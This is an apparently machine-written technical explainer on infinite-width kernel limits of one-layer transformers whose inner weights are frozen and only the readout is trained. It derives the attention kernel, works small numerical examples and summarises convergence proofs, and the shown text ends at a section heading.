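# Kernel limits of transformers: infinite width with only the final layer trained

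## Random features, kernel regression and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (in text, words or fragments of words) and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible next token or a single score for the whole sequence. Today's language models use this architecture. Training normally adjusts every weight in the network at once, which is hard to analyse because the features inside the network keep changing while the last layer adapts to them.

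A much simpler procedure than training the whole network is to draw all the weights at random, freeze everything except the final linear layer (the *readout*), and fit only that layer to the data. For very wide networks, we can work out exactly what a transformer trained this way can do. As the width grows without bound, fitting the readout becomes regression with a fixed *kernel*, a function $K(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are, and the result no longer depends on the particular random weights.

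Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that training only the readout of a wide one-layer transformer is enough to solve a family of symbolic tasks, even on symbols that never occur in the training data. Fully connected networks fail at tasks of this kind even when gradient descent adjusts all their weights. Since the transformer's inner layers are not trained, its success must come from the architecture and the linear fit of the readout.

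### The parts of a transformer

The notation here follows Boix-Adserà and colleagues, whose network has one attention layer and one MLP. The input is a string of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $m$. Write it as a matrix $X$ with $T$ rows and $m$ columns, in which row $i$ has a 1 in the column of the $i$-th token and zeros elsewhere. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector of length $d_{emb}$ and adds a second vector that marks its position:

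$$Z_0 = XW_E + \gamma P.$$

The matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each vocabulary item, $P$ holds one for each position (the positional encodings), and the number $\gamma$ sets how strongly position counts. Without $P$, attention would not depend on word order.

An attention head then mixes information between positions. Let $z_i$ be row $i$ of $Z_0$. The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query $W_Qz_i$, a key $W_Kz_i$ and a value $W_Vz_i$, each of length $d_{head}$. In the gloss that Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives for trained models, the query stands for the context a token needs, the key for the context it offers and the value for the content it passes along. In a frozen random network they are just three random projections of the same vector. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a scaled inner product of query and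 key, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\beta\,(W_Qz_i)\cdot(W_Kz_j)}{d_{emb}\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

For each $i$ the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head computes a weighted average over the tokens. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The number $\beta$ controls how sharp the average is: at $\beta=0$ every token counts equally, and at large $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. The output of the head at position $i$ is

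$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}\,d_{emb}}}\,W_O^\top\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_Vz_j,$$

where $W_O$ carries the average back to length $d_{emb}$.

A transformer runs $H$ such heads side by side, each with its own four matrices. Every string ends with the same special token, which occurs nowhere else, and the network uses only the output at that last position. Call $z_1$ the sum of the $H$ head outputs there, divided by $\sqrt H$. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, the ordinary fully connected kind of network) and the readout finish the computation:

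$$z_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{mlp}}}\,W_B^\top\,\phi\!\left(\frac{W_Az_1}{\sqrt{d_{emb}}}\right), \qquad f(X) = w_U\cdot z_2.$$

The nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is the ReLU, $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$.

All the weights before $w_U$, called the *inner weights*, have independent standard normal entries and stay fixed. Training changes only the readout $w_U$, which starts at zero. *Width* means the dimensions $d_{emb}$, $d_{head}$ and $d_{mlp}$, not the number of heads $H$. The square roots keep the typical size of every intermediate number constant as the dimensions grow. Full-size transformers stack many such blocks, with residual connections that add a layer's input to its output and normalisation steps that rescale the vectors in between. The one-layer network here has no residual connections or normalisation.

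### Random features

With the inner weights frozen, $z_2$ is a fixed list of numbers for each input, and $f$ is linear in the weights that are still trained. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) call this setup *random features* in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, because only the top layer is trained and the other layers keep their random initial weights.

A network with one hidden layer and no attention shows why a kernel appears. Let it have $D$ hidden units with random weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_D$, and collect their outputs in a feature vector $h(x)$ with entries $\phi(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt D$. The similarity of two inputs, as the readout gets to use it, is the inner product of their features:

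$$K_D(x,x') = h(x)\cdot h(x') = \frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x').$$

This is an average of $D$ independent draws of the same random quantity. By the law of large numbers it settles, as $D$ grows, on the expected value

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb E_w\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

No individual weight appears on the right-hand side. What remains is the distribution of the weights and the shape of $\phi$.

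For the ReLU with standard normal weights the expectation has a closed form, which Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, reproduce from earlier work on kernels. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ it is

$$K = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

When $\theta = 60°$, or $\pi/3$, $\sin\theta = 0.866$ and $(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta = 1.047$. Their sum, 1.913, divided by $2\pi$ gives $K = 0.304$. The kernel of a vector with itself is 0.5, so the two inputs have a normalised similarity of 0.61, slightly more than their cosine of 0.5. A finite network only approximates this kernel value. A single product $\phi(w\cdot x)\phi(w\cdot x')$ has a standard deviation of about 0.78, so 100 hidden units estimate the kernel to within roughly 0.08, and 10,000 to within roughly 0.008.

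Deeper networks repeat the step. Lee and colleagues showed that the kernel of each layer follows from the kernel of the layer below:

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big].$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0. Their variances are the kernel values of $x$ and of $x'$ with themselves in layer $l-1$, and their covariance is the kernel value between $x$ and $x'$ in that layer. The calculation needs only these three numbers from the layer below. (Lee and colleagues also include terms for the variance of the weights and of the biases.) In the ReLU example, the normalised similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over three layers. With enough depth it approaches 1 for every pair of inputs, so a very deep frozen network of this type performs poorly. The same formula applies to the MLP block of a transformer. Attention needs a new calculation because its averaging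 weights are themselves random and depend on the input.

Two lines of research reached these objects from opposite starting points. One began in the mid-1990s, when Radford Neal studied what happens to a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer as its width goes to infinity. Neal showed that a limit exists, and Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, then derived the kernel for certain choices of $\phi$. Extending this to several hidden layers took another two decades. Lee and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one at a time, while Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence when all the widths grow together.

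Kernel methods need a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, which becomes unmanageable for large datasets. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, avoided the table by drawing random features whose inner products approximate a kernel chosen in advance, then running ordinary linear regression on those features. The results therefore depend on how well the chosen kernel suits the task. One version uses $D$ cosine waves of random frequency, and its chance of missing a given kernel value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. About 1,060 features are enough for an error below 0.1 with 99 percent probability. On a dataset of 522,000 forest plots, features from randomly shifted grids reached 2.2 percent error in 25 minutes, while an exact kernel machine had needed 44 hours for the same error. The cosine features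 had an error of 11.6 percent on that dataset.

The term "random features" has another use in the transformer literature. Some methods reduce the compute needed for attention by replacing the exponential in the softmax with an inner product of random features, so that compute grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically. These methods approximate one operation inside a transformer whose weights are all trained as usual, so they are separate from the limit in which only the final layer is trained.

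### Kernel ridge regression

Suppose there are $n$ training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Fitting the readout $w$ means minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i - w\cdot h(x_i)\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The second term, the *ridge*, penalises large readout weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The function that minimises the whole expression is

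$$f(x) = y^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x).$$

Here $y$ is the list of training labels, $K$ is the Gram matrix (the $n\times n$ table of kernel values $K(x_i,x_j)$ between training examples), $I$ is the identity matrix, and $k(x)$ is the list of kernel values between the new input $x$ and each training example. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training data. The formula no longer contains the features, so we can use it at infinite width, where writing them down would be impossible.

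Training the readout by gradient descent reaches the same solution. At each step, the gradient of the squared error is a linear combination of the feature vectors $h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)$. A readout that starts at zero therefore always has the form $w=\sum_i\alpha_ih(x_i)$, so the prediction is $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$. The loss is convex in $w$ and has a single minimum when $\lambda>0$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\lambda\alpha = y-K\alpha$, hence $\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, the formula above.

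Without a ridge penalty, a wide network usually has infinitely many readouts that fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero then converges to the one with the smallest norm, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains for linear regression in general. If the readout started at random values instead, the network would begin as a random function, which training would correct at the training points but never fully remove elsewhere.

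In a small example with the ReLU kernel, one training input is at angle 0° with label $+1$, another is at 90° with label $-1$, and the test input is at 60°. The Gram matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.159 off it, and the kernel values between the test input and the two training inputs are $k(x)=(0.304,\,0.440)$. Without a ridge, the prediction is $-0.40$, which is negative because the test input is closer to the negative example. With $\lambda=0.1$, the prediction shrinks to $-0.31$, and the fitted values at the training points shrink from exactly $\pm1$ to $\pm0.77$.

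Labellings that correspond to larger eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are easier to learn. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.659 for equal labels and 0.341 for opposite ones, so gradient training without a ridge fits a shared label almost twice as fast as a contrast. A kernel needs a great deal of data to learn a distinction whose eigenvalue is very small, and cannot learn it at all if the eigenvalue is zero. We therefore have to know a frozen transformer's kernel to determine whether it can do a task.

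At finite width the same formula holds with $K_D$ in place of $K$. The random errors in $K_D$ do not quite cancel on average over many frozen networks, because the prediction contains a matrix inverse. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, calculated the resulting shift in average training and test error and found that, for a fixed dataset and a fixed positive ridge, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. A small ridge amplifies the errors in the kernel, so large width alone does not guarantee that the infinite-width formula is accurate.

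### The Gaussian process reading and the neural tangent kernel

The kernel $K$ is also called the NNGP kernel, for *neural network Gaussian process*. The name comes from studying the network without training, with a random readout. If the readout entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the output $f(x)$ is a sum of many small random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. Its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K(x,x')$, which is what defines $f$ as a Gaussian process. This result requires the readout weights to be independent of the hidden ones, a condition that the theorem in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) makes explicit.

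A Bayesian treats this random function as a prior, meaning a description of beliefs before seeing data, and updates it on the training labels without using gradient descent. If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$, the updated mean is exactly $y^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x)$, the same prediction that kernel ridge regression makes with this kernel. The Bayesian procedure also gives an error bar. In the small example with $\lambda=0.1$, the prediction is $-0.31$ with a standard deviation of 0.34.

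Lee and colleagues tested this form of prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 45,000 training images, their best ReLU kernel classified 55.7 percent of test images correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for their best fully trained ReLU network. They saw no clear advantage from learning features. The result is striking but narrow, because both models were fully connected and did not use the layout of the images.

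The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) belongs to yet another procedure, in which gradient descent trains all the weights. It measures how much a small training step on input $x'$ changes the output at $x$, and it is the inner product of the two gradients of $f$ with respect to every weight. For the network with one hidden layer and readout entries of variance 1, its infinite-width form is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\phi(w\cdot x')\big]}_{\text{readout}} + \underbrace{(x\cdot x')\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(w\cdot x)\phi'(w\cdot x')\big]}_{\text{inner weights}}.$$

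The gradient with respect to the readout is the feature vector, so the readout contributes the NNGP kernel to the NTK, and the inner weights add a second term. At 60° the readout contributes 0.304 and the inner weights 0.167, for a total of 0.471. The NTK is 1 at 0°, so its normalised value at 60° is 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the NNGP kernel. In deeper networks, as Bachmann and colleagues set out, each layer multiplies the NTK of the layer below by a factor from the derivative of $\phi$ and then adds its own NNGP kernel. The statement that infinitely wide networks "are kernel machines" can refer to either kernel, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

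The NTK describes training well only when it stays constant, which happens in *lazy training*, where each weight moves so little that the inner features stay close to their random start. Halverson describes the network in this regime as well approximated by its linearisation, a model linear in the weight changes. Lazy training still differs from freezing the inner weights, because a very large number of them, each moving by a tiny amount, can together shift the output as much as the readout does. The extra 0.167 in the example is their contribution.

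The opposite of lazy training is *feature learning* (also called the "rich" regime), in which the inner features change substantially in response to the data. The kernel defined by those features changes too, and according to Lavie and colleagues it moves toward the function the network has to learn. Halverson says of the lazy limit, where the kernel and features stay fixed, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." An infinitely wide network can be in either regime when all layers are trained, depending on the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate, and on how both vary with width. If the inner weights are frozen, no choice of scale will make the network learn features.

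## Deriving the kernel of a transformer with a trained output layer

The readout depends on the frozen network's features only through their inner products. To find the kernel, we can send two strings through the same random network and track the inner product of their representations layer by layer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues do this for the one-layer transformer in an appendix derivation that they label informal. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the one-hot matrices of two strings of $T$ tokens, each ending in the same special token #.

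### Embeddings and attention scores

Row $i$ of $Z_0(X)$ is the random vector of the $i$-th token plus $\gamma$ times the random vector of position $i$. Its inner product with row $j$ of $Z_0(Y)$, divided by $d_{emb}$, is an average over $d_{emb}$ coordinates, so it settles on its expected value as the embedding dimension grows. The token vectors contribute 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 if they differ, since different vocabulary items have independent vectors. The position vectors contribute $\gamma^2$ if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. In matrix form,

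$$\frac{1}{d_{emb}}Z_0(X)Z_0(Y)^\top \;\to\; C_{XY} = XY^\top+\gamma^2 I.$$

For "dog bites man #" and "man bites dog #" this table of token similarities is

$$C_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}\gamma^2&0&1&0\\0&1+\gamma^2&0&0\\1&0&\gamma^2&0\\0&0&0&1+\gamma^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two off-diagonal 1s come from "dog" and "man", which have swapped places. "Bites" and # match in both token and position. The table records only which tokens are equal and which positions coincide, so renaming the tokens the same way in both strings does not change it.

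Attention comes next. The network uses only the output at the last position, so the only query that matters is that of #. Let $m_j(X)$ be the score that it gives to token $j$ before multiplication by $\beta$. This is a scaled sum of $d_{head}$ products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. If we hold the embeddings fixed, the products are independent of one another, and they have mean zero because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are independent. The central limit theorem then makes the scores Gaussian as $d_{head}$ grows, jointly for all tokens of both strings. Their covariance is the similarity of the two queries multiplied by the similarity of the two keys:

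$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(m_i(X),m_j(Y)\big)=\frac{z_T(X)\cdot z_T(Y)}{d_{emb}}\cdot\frac{z_i(X)\cdot z_j(Y)}{d_{emb}}\;\to\;(1+\gamma^2)\,(C_{XY})_{ij}.$$

The factor $1+\gamma^2$ is the similarity of # with itself at the last position. It is the same for every pair of strings, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues absorb it into $\beta$ in their main text. In the formulas below, $\beta$ also means $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$ times the $\beta$ in the network's definition, which makes it 41 percent larger at $\gamma=1$. The scores then have covariance $C_{XY}$ between strings $X$ and $Y$, and $C_{XX}$ and $C_{YY}$ within each string.

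There is a simple way to generate scores with this covariance. Draw one standard normal number $g_v$ for each vocabulary item $v$ and one number $p_j$ for each position $j$, and set

$$m_j(X)=g_{x_j}+\gamma\,p_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th token of the string. Use the same draws for $Y$. In the limit, then, a random head amounts to a random importance for each word and each position, and it applies the same importances to every string it reads.

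### Averaging over the heads

The head turns its scores into attention weights $a(X)=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta m(X))$ and averages the value vectors with them. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ then act as random projections, which on average preserve inner products. For one head, the inner product between its outputs on the two strings, divided by $d_{emb}$, therefore approaches

$$a(X)^\top C_{XY}\,a(Y)=\sum_{i,j}a_i(X)\,a_j(Y)\,(C_{XY})_{ij}.$$

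This number is still random at infinite width, because each string has only $T$ scores per head and they do not average out. The network adds up $H$ heads and divides by $\sqrt H$. Outputs of different heads are nearly orthogonal, since each head has its own independent matrices, so their cross terms vanish and an average of $H$ single-head values remains. As $H$ grows, that average converges to the expected value, and this gives the attention kernel:

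$$K_{attn}(X,Y)=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{softmax}(\beta m(X))^\top\,(XY^\top+\gamma^2I)\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta m(Y))\Big].$$

A short example shows how much averaging over heads matters. Take the strings "A #" and "B #", set $\gamma=0$, and let $\beta$ be so large that each head puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. A single infinitely wide head then gives a kernel value of 1 if it selects # in both strings and 0 otherwise. Selecting # in both strings requires # to score higher than A and B, which happens with probability 1/3. Only the average over many heads comes close to 1/3, with a typical error of 0.14 for 12 heads and 0.05 for 100 heads. Other scalings of the scores remove this randomness, but they have drawbacks that depend on how the limit is set up.

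### What attention contributes

The attention kernel compares two random soft averages over tokens, one for each string. The averages are correlated because identical tokens get the same random score, apart from the positional term. If a head gives "cat" a high score, it puts more weight on "cat" in every string that contains the word, which makes those strings more similar.

Without attention scores, at $\beta=0$, each token has weight $1/T$ and the expectation disappears:

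$$K_{attn}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_v n_v(X)\,n_v(Y)+\frac{\gamma^2}{T},$$

where $n_v(X)$ counts how often item $v$ occurs in $X$. This is an inner product of word frequencies plus a constant. The positional encodings have no other effect here, since every string contains every position exactly once. Uniform averaging therefore gives "dog bites man #" and "man bites dog #" identical features, and no readout can tell them apart.

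Without positional encodings, attention does not account for word order. The kernel depends on word order only when both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive, because a token's weight then depends on its position.

Even with $\gamma=0$, though, attention changes which strings count as similar. In the sharp limit, as $\beta$ goes to infinity, a head selects the vocabulary item with the highest random number among those in the string. It selects the same item in both strings exactly when the highest number in their combined vocabulary belongs to an item they share. The chance of this is

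$$K_{attn}(X,Y)\to\frac{\text{number of distinct items in both strings}}{\text{number of distinct items in either string}}.$$

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to infinity, the kernel therefore moves from comparing word frequencies to comparing sets of words. For "A #" and "B #" the calculation can also be done at $\beta=1$ by numerical integration:

| | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
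| $K_{attn}$ of "A #" with itself | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| $K_{attn}$ of "A #" with "B #" | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The second row rises above 0.25 only because the two strings share the score of #. If their scores were independent, the row would stay at 0.25 for every $\beta$.

Repeated symbols also affect the kernel between strings that have no ordinary symbol in common. In the sharp limit, "A A #" has a kernel value of 1/3 with "B B #" and 1/4 with "B C #", while the value for "A B #" and "C D #" is 1/5. Uniform averaging gives 1/9 for all three pairs. Under uniform averaging, repetition does change a string's similarity with itself, which is 5/9 for "A A #" and 3/9 for "A B #", and the MLP can make some use of this difference. But attention makes the comparison between strings depend on their patterns of repetition, which matters for tasks whose test symbols never occur in training.

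### The MLP and the readout

The MLP step is the one for ordinary fully connected networks, with the attention kernel as its input:

$$K_{trans}(X,Y)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big],\qquad (u,v)\sim N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K_{attn}(X,X)&K_{attn}(X,Y)\\K_{attn}(Y,X)&K_{attn}(Y,Y)\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The last frozen matrix, $W_B$, is another random projection and leaves the limit unchanged.

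For the ReLU, the expectation equals the product of the two standard deviations times the same function of the angle $\theta$ as for unit vectors, where $\cos\theta$ is now the normalised attention kernel. For "A #" and "B #" at $\beta=1$, $\cos\theta=0.283/0.637=0.44$. This gives $K_{trans}=0.182$ between the two strings and $0.318$ between each string and itself, so their normalised similarity is $0.182/0.318=0.57$.

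Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a cosine, $\phi(t)=\cos(b_1t+b_2)$, in their main theorem. Its expectation is also explicit, and at $b_2=\pi/4$ it becomes especially simple:

$$K_{trans}(X,Y)=\tfrac12\,e^{-b_1^2D^2/2},\qquad D^2=K_{attn}(X,X)+K_{attn}(Y,Y)-2K_{attn}(X,Y).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two strings as attention represents them. The frozen transformer acts as a Gaussian kernel, a standard choice in kernel regression, applied to that distance.

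Fitting the readout is then kernel ridge regression with $K_{trans}$. The kernel is the limit of $z_2(X)\cdot z_2(Y)/d_{emb}$. Without the division by $d_{emb}$, the inner product grows with the width. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, multiply the network's output by $1/\sqrt{d_{emb}}$ so that the penalty on the readout has the same effect at every width.

Suppose we train on "A #" and "B #", with the ReLU kernel above and no ridge, and test on "C #". If both training labels are $+1$, the prediction is 0.73. "C #" shares # with both training strings, so its prediction is most of the way from 0 to their label. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction is exactly 0, because "C #" has the same kernel value with both strings.

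### The rule for deep networks

A network with several attention layers needs more bookkeeping. The second layer reads all positions of the first, so the kernel must keep a full $T\times T$ table of similarities for each pair of inputs, not just the value at the last position. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, derive the rule that takes this table from one layer to the next. Let $\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')$ be the similarity between position $i$ of input $x$ and position $j$ of input $x'$ as they enter an attention layer, and let $G_{ai}(x)$ be the score that the query at position $a$ gives to the key at position $i$. In the limit the scores are Gaussian with mean zero, independent between heads, and within one head they have covariance

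$$\mathbb E\big[G_{ai}(x)\,G_{bj}(x')\big]=\tilde\kappa_{ab}(x,x')\,\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x').$$

The first factor compares the queries and the second the keys. If $\zeta$ denotes the function that turns scores into weights, normally the softmax over each row, the similarities after the layer are

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')\,\mathbb E\big[\zeta(G(x))_{ai}\,\zeta(G(x'))_{bj}\big].$$

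After the attention layer, the similarity of positions $a$ and $b$ is a weighted sum of all the similarities between the two inputs before the layer. The weight on the pair $(i,j)$ is the average product of $a$'s attention to $i$ and $b$'s attention to $j$. An MLP after the attention layer applies $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ to each pair of positions separately. Repeating the two operations gives the kernel of a stack of any fixed depth.

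The one-layer kernel derived earlier is a special case. The embeddings enter the attention layer with $\tilde\kappa(X,Y)=XY^\top+\gamma^2I$. Both queries are at the last position, so $a=b=T$. Both strings end in #, so the query factor is $\tilde\kappa_{TT}(X,Y)=1+\gamma^2$. The score covariance becomes $(1+\gamma^2)(XY^\top+\gamma^2I)_{ij}$, which matches the earlier result before the constant was absorbed into $\beta$. Replacing $\zeta$ with the softmax of $\beta G$ makes the sum over $i$ and $j$ equal to $K_{attn}$, written entry by entry.

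They also treat positions in equivalent ways. Hron and colleagues mix the token similarities with a table $R$ of position similarities, replacing $\tilde\kappa$ by $\alpha\tilde\kappa+(1-\alpha)R$. Choosing $R=I$ and $\alpha=1/(1+\gamma^2)$ gives $XY^\top+\gamma^2I$ up to an overall factor, so $\gamma=1$ gives token and position equal weight. $R$ can also assign similarity to positions that don't match exactly. In one version, $R_{ab}$ decreases smoothly with the distance between relative positions, which is $|4/7-2/9|\approx 0.35$ for the fourth token of seven and the second of nine. Neighbouring tokens then receive similar scores, and the formula also works for strings of different lengths. Another version adds the positional table to the queries and keys but not to the values, so position affects a head's attention weights but not the values it combines.

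### Computing the kernel with and without the softmax

The MLP expectation has a closed form for common choices of $\phi$, but Hron and colleagues describe the softmax expectation as intractable. We can estimate it by simulation: draw scores for both inputs, apply the softmax, combine the weights with $\tilde\kappa$, and average over many draws. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, find that a prediction obtained this way takes on the order of $P\,N_{MC}\,T^3$ operations with $P$ training examples and $N_{MC}$ draws, and has an error that scales as $\sqrt{P/N_{MC}}$. If the training set doubles, we need twice as many draws to keep the same error, so a single prediction takes four times as many operations. The similarity tables also need a lot of storage. For 1,000 inputs of 100 tokens each, the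 tables for all pairs contain $10^{10}$ numbers, or half that if we use their symmetry.

Hron and colleagues choose a different way out and replace the softmax. If $\zeta$ is the identity, the raw scores serve as weights. They can be negative and need not add up to 1, but their expected product is simply the score covariance. Putting that covariance into the rule gives

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\tilde\kappa_{ij}\cdot\tilde\kappa_{ab}\,\tilde\kappa_{ij}=\tilde\kappa_{ab}(x,x')\,\big\|\tilde\kappa(x,x')\big\|_F^2.$$

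The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the table's entries. Identity attention therefore multiplies every old similarity between two inputs by the same number, which measures how much the inputs have in common overall.

For the embeddings of the one-layer network we can count this number directly:

$$\big\|XY^\top+\gamma^2I\big\|_F^2=(\text{equal token pairs})+2\gamma^2\,(\text{positions with equal tokens})+\gamma^4T.$$

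The middle term makes the kernel sensitive to word order. At $\gamma=1$, pairing "dog bites man #" with itself gives $4+8+4=16$, and pairing it with "man bites dog #" gives $4+4+4=12$. The query factor $1+\gamma^2=2$ doubles these values to 32 and 24. The normalised similarity is therefore 0.75, compared with 1 under uniform averaging.

The closed form takes little compute, but it is the kernel of a network with identity attention instead of softmax. In tests on images with finite trained networks, identity attention did better than softmax, which is part of the argument for the substitution. However, its kernel loses information about repeated symbols that the softmax kernel keeps. For strings that share only #, the squared norm is 1 at $\gamma=0$ and does not depend on the pattern of repeated symbols at any value of $\gamma$, so the differences between 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 in the sharp softmax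 limit disappear. A result about identity attention on symbolic tasks would therefore need separate support before it could be applied to ordinary transformers.

Hron and colleagues also consider using the ReLU for $\zeta$. The ReLU keeps the weights nonnegative but does not normalise them, and the expectation is tractable in this case too.

### Skip connections and layer normalisation

With a skip (or residual) connection, suppose the layer computes $\sqrt\alpha$ times its input plus $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ times the attention output. The attention branch ends in fresh random weights with mean zero, so the products between the two branches average out, and the kernels add:

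$$\kappa_{ab}=\alpha\,\tilde\kappa_{ab}+(1-\alpha)\,\kappa^{attn}_{ab}.$$

Here $\kappa^{attn}$ is the output of the attention rule. The square roots keep the variance from growing with depth. A plain sum of input and output would add the two kernels with weight 1 each.

In the one-layer network, a skip connection around attention would help little. The last token is always #, so the inputs at that position have similarity $1+\gamma^2$ for every pair of strings. The connection would add a constant to the kernel and make all strings look more alike. It becomes useful when the network reads out other positions or has more attention layers, because it then preserves each position's original content.

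The kernel rule for layer normalisation, which Hron and colleagues take from earlier work by Greg Yang, divides by the two self-similarities:

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\frac{\tilde\kappa_{ab}(x,x')}{\sqrt{\tilde\kappa_{aa}(x,x)\,\tilde\kappa_{bb}(x',x')}}.$$

Normalising after attention gives every position similarity 1 with itself, and the kernel's entries are then all cosines. For "A #" and "B #" at $\beta=1$, it raises the similarity between the two from 0.283 to 0.44.

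Hron and colleagues remark that the common factor in identity attention disappears when layer normalisation follows. By this rule, the factor cancels exactly for two positions of the same input. Between different inputs, the ratio of $\|\tilde\kappa(x,x')\|_F^2$ to $\|\tilde\kappa(x,x)\|_F\,\|\tilde\kappa(x',x')\|_F$ remains. In the "dog bites man" example this ratio is $12/16=0.75$, and it is the only information about word order in this kernel at the last position.

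### From informal derivation to proof

The step-by-step argument applies the law of large numbers to one layer at a time, as if each earlier layer had already reached its limit. In a real network, all the dimensions are finite at once. The heads are also not fully independent, because they share the same random embeddings as input. Cross terms between heads far outnumber the heads, so it is not obvious that these terms vanish when $H$ grows along with the other dimensions.

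Guan and Bradic close these gaps for the one-layer network without skip connections or layer normalisation. They show that, for any finite set of inputs, the largest difference between the finite network's kernel and $K_{trans}$ over all pairs in the set tends to zero in probability as $H$, $d_{emb}$, $d_{head}$ and $d_{mlp}$ go to infinity. The activation $\phi$ may grow at most linearly, which covers the ReLU and the cosine.

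The proof splits the finite attention kernel into products between different heads and products within the same head. Given the embeddings and scores, the cross-head products have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The mean square of their total is at most of order $1/d_{emb}$ regardless of $H$, so the number of heads can grow at any rate relative to the embedding dimension. The same-head products are independent of one another given the embeddings. Their average has a variance of order $1/H$, so it approaches its conditional mean as $H$ grows.

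It remains to show that this mean converges to $K_{attn}$. The softmax prevented a closed form, but it makes this proof easier because attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The absolute value of the quantity inside the expectation is therefore at most the largest absolute value in the similarity table. This bound lets Guan and Bradic pass from convergence of the scores to convergence of the expectation. The MLP contributes two more errors, with variances of order $1/d_{mlp}$ from the hidden units and $1/d_{emb}$ from the final projection. Since the set of inputs is finite, convergence for each pair implies convergence for all pairs together.

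The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it keeps the string length and the dataset fixed as the network grows. It still justifies the infinite-width predictor for a given training set and test input. With a fixed positive ridge, the ridge-regression prediction depends continuously on the kernel values, so the finite network's predictions converge along with its kernel.

Hron and colleagues prove their layer rule for deep stacks by induction. If the inputs to an attention layer converge to a Gaussian process with independent coordinates, so do its outputs, as long as the number of heads and the dimensions all go to infinity. The heads share their input, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. The proof instead uses a version for *exchangeable* variables, whose joint distribution stays the same when we permute them. The theorem concerns the distribution of a random network's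 outputs, but a trained readout requires the inner products of the features to converge, which Hron and colleagues prove as a lemma. They also extend the argument to positional encodings.

Guan and Bradic also replace the squared error with the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, training the readout of the frozen network then amounts to choosing coefficients $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ that minimise

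$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(K\alpha)_i}\big)+\frac\lambda2\,\alpha^\top K\alpha.$$

The predictor is again a sum of kernel values weighted by these coefficients, but the coefficients have no closed form and must be computed iteratively. For any fixed coefficients, the finite network's objective converges in probability to the same expression with $K_{trans}$ in place of the finite kernel.

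## When the limit holds: score scaling, number of heads, depth and sequence length

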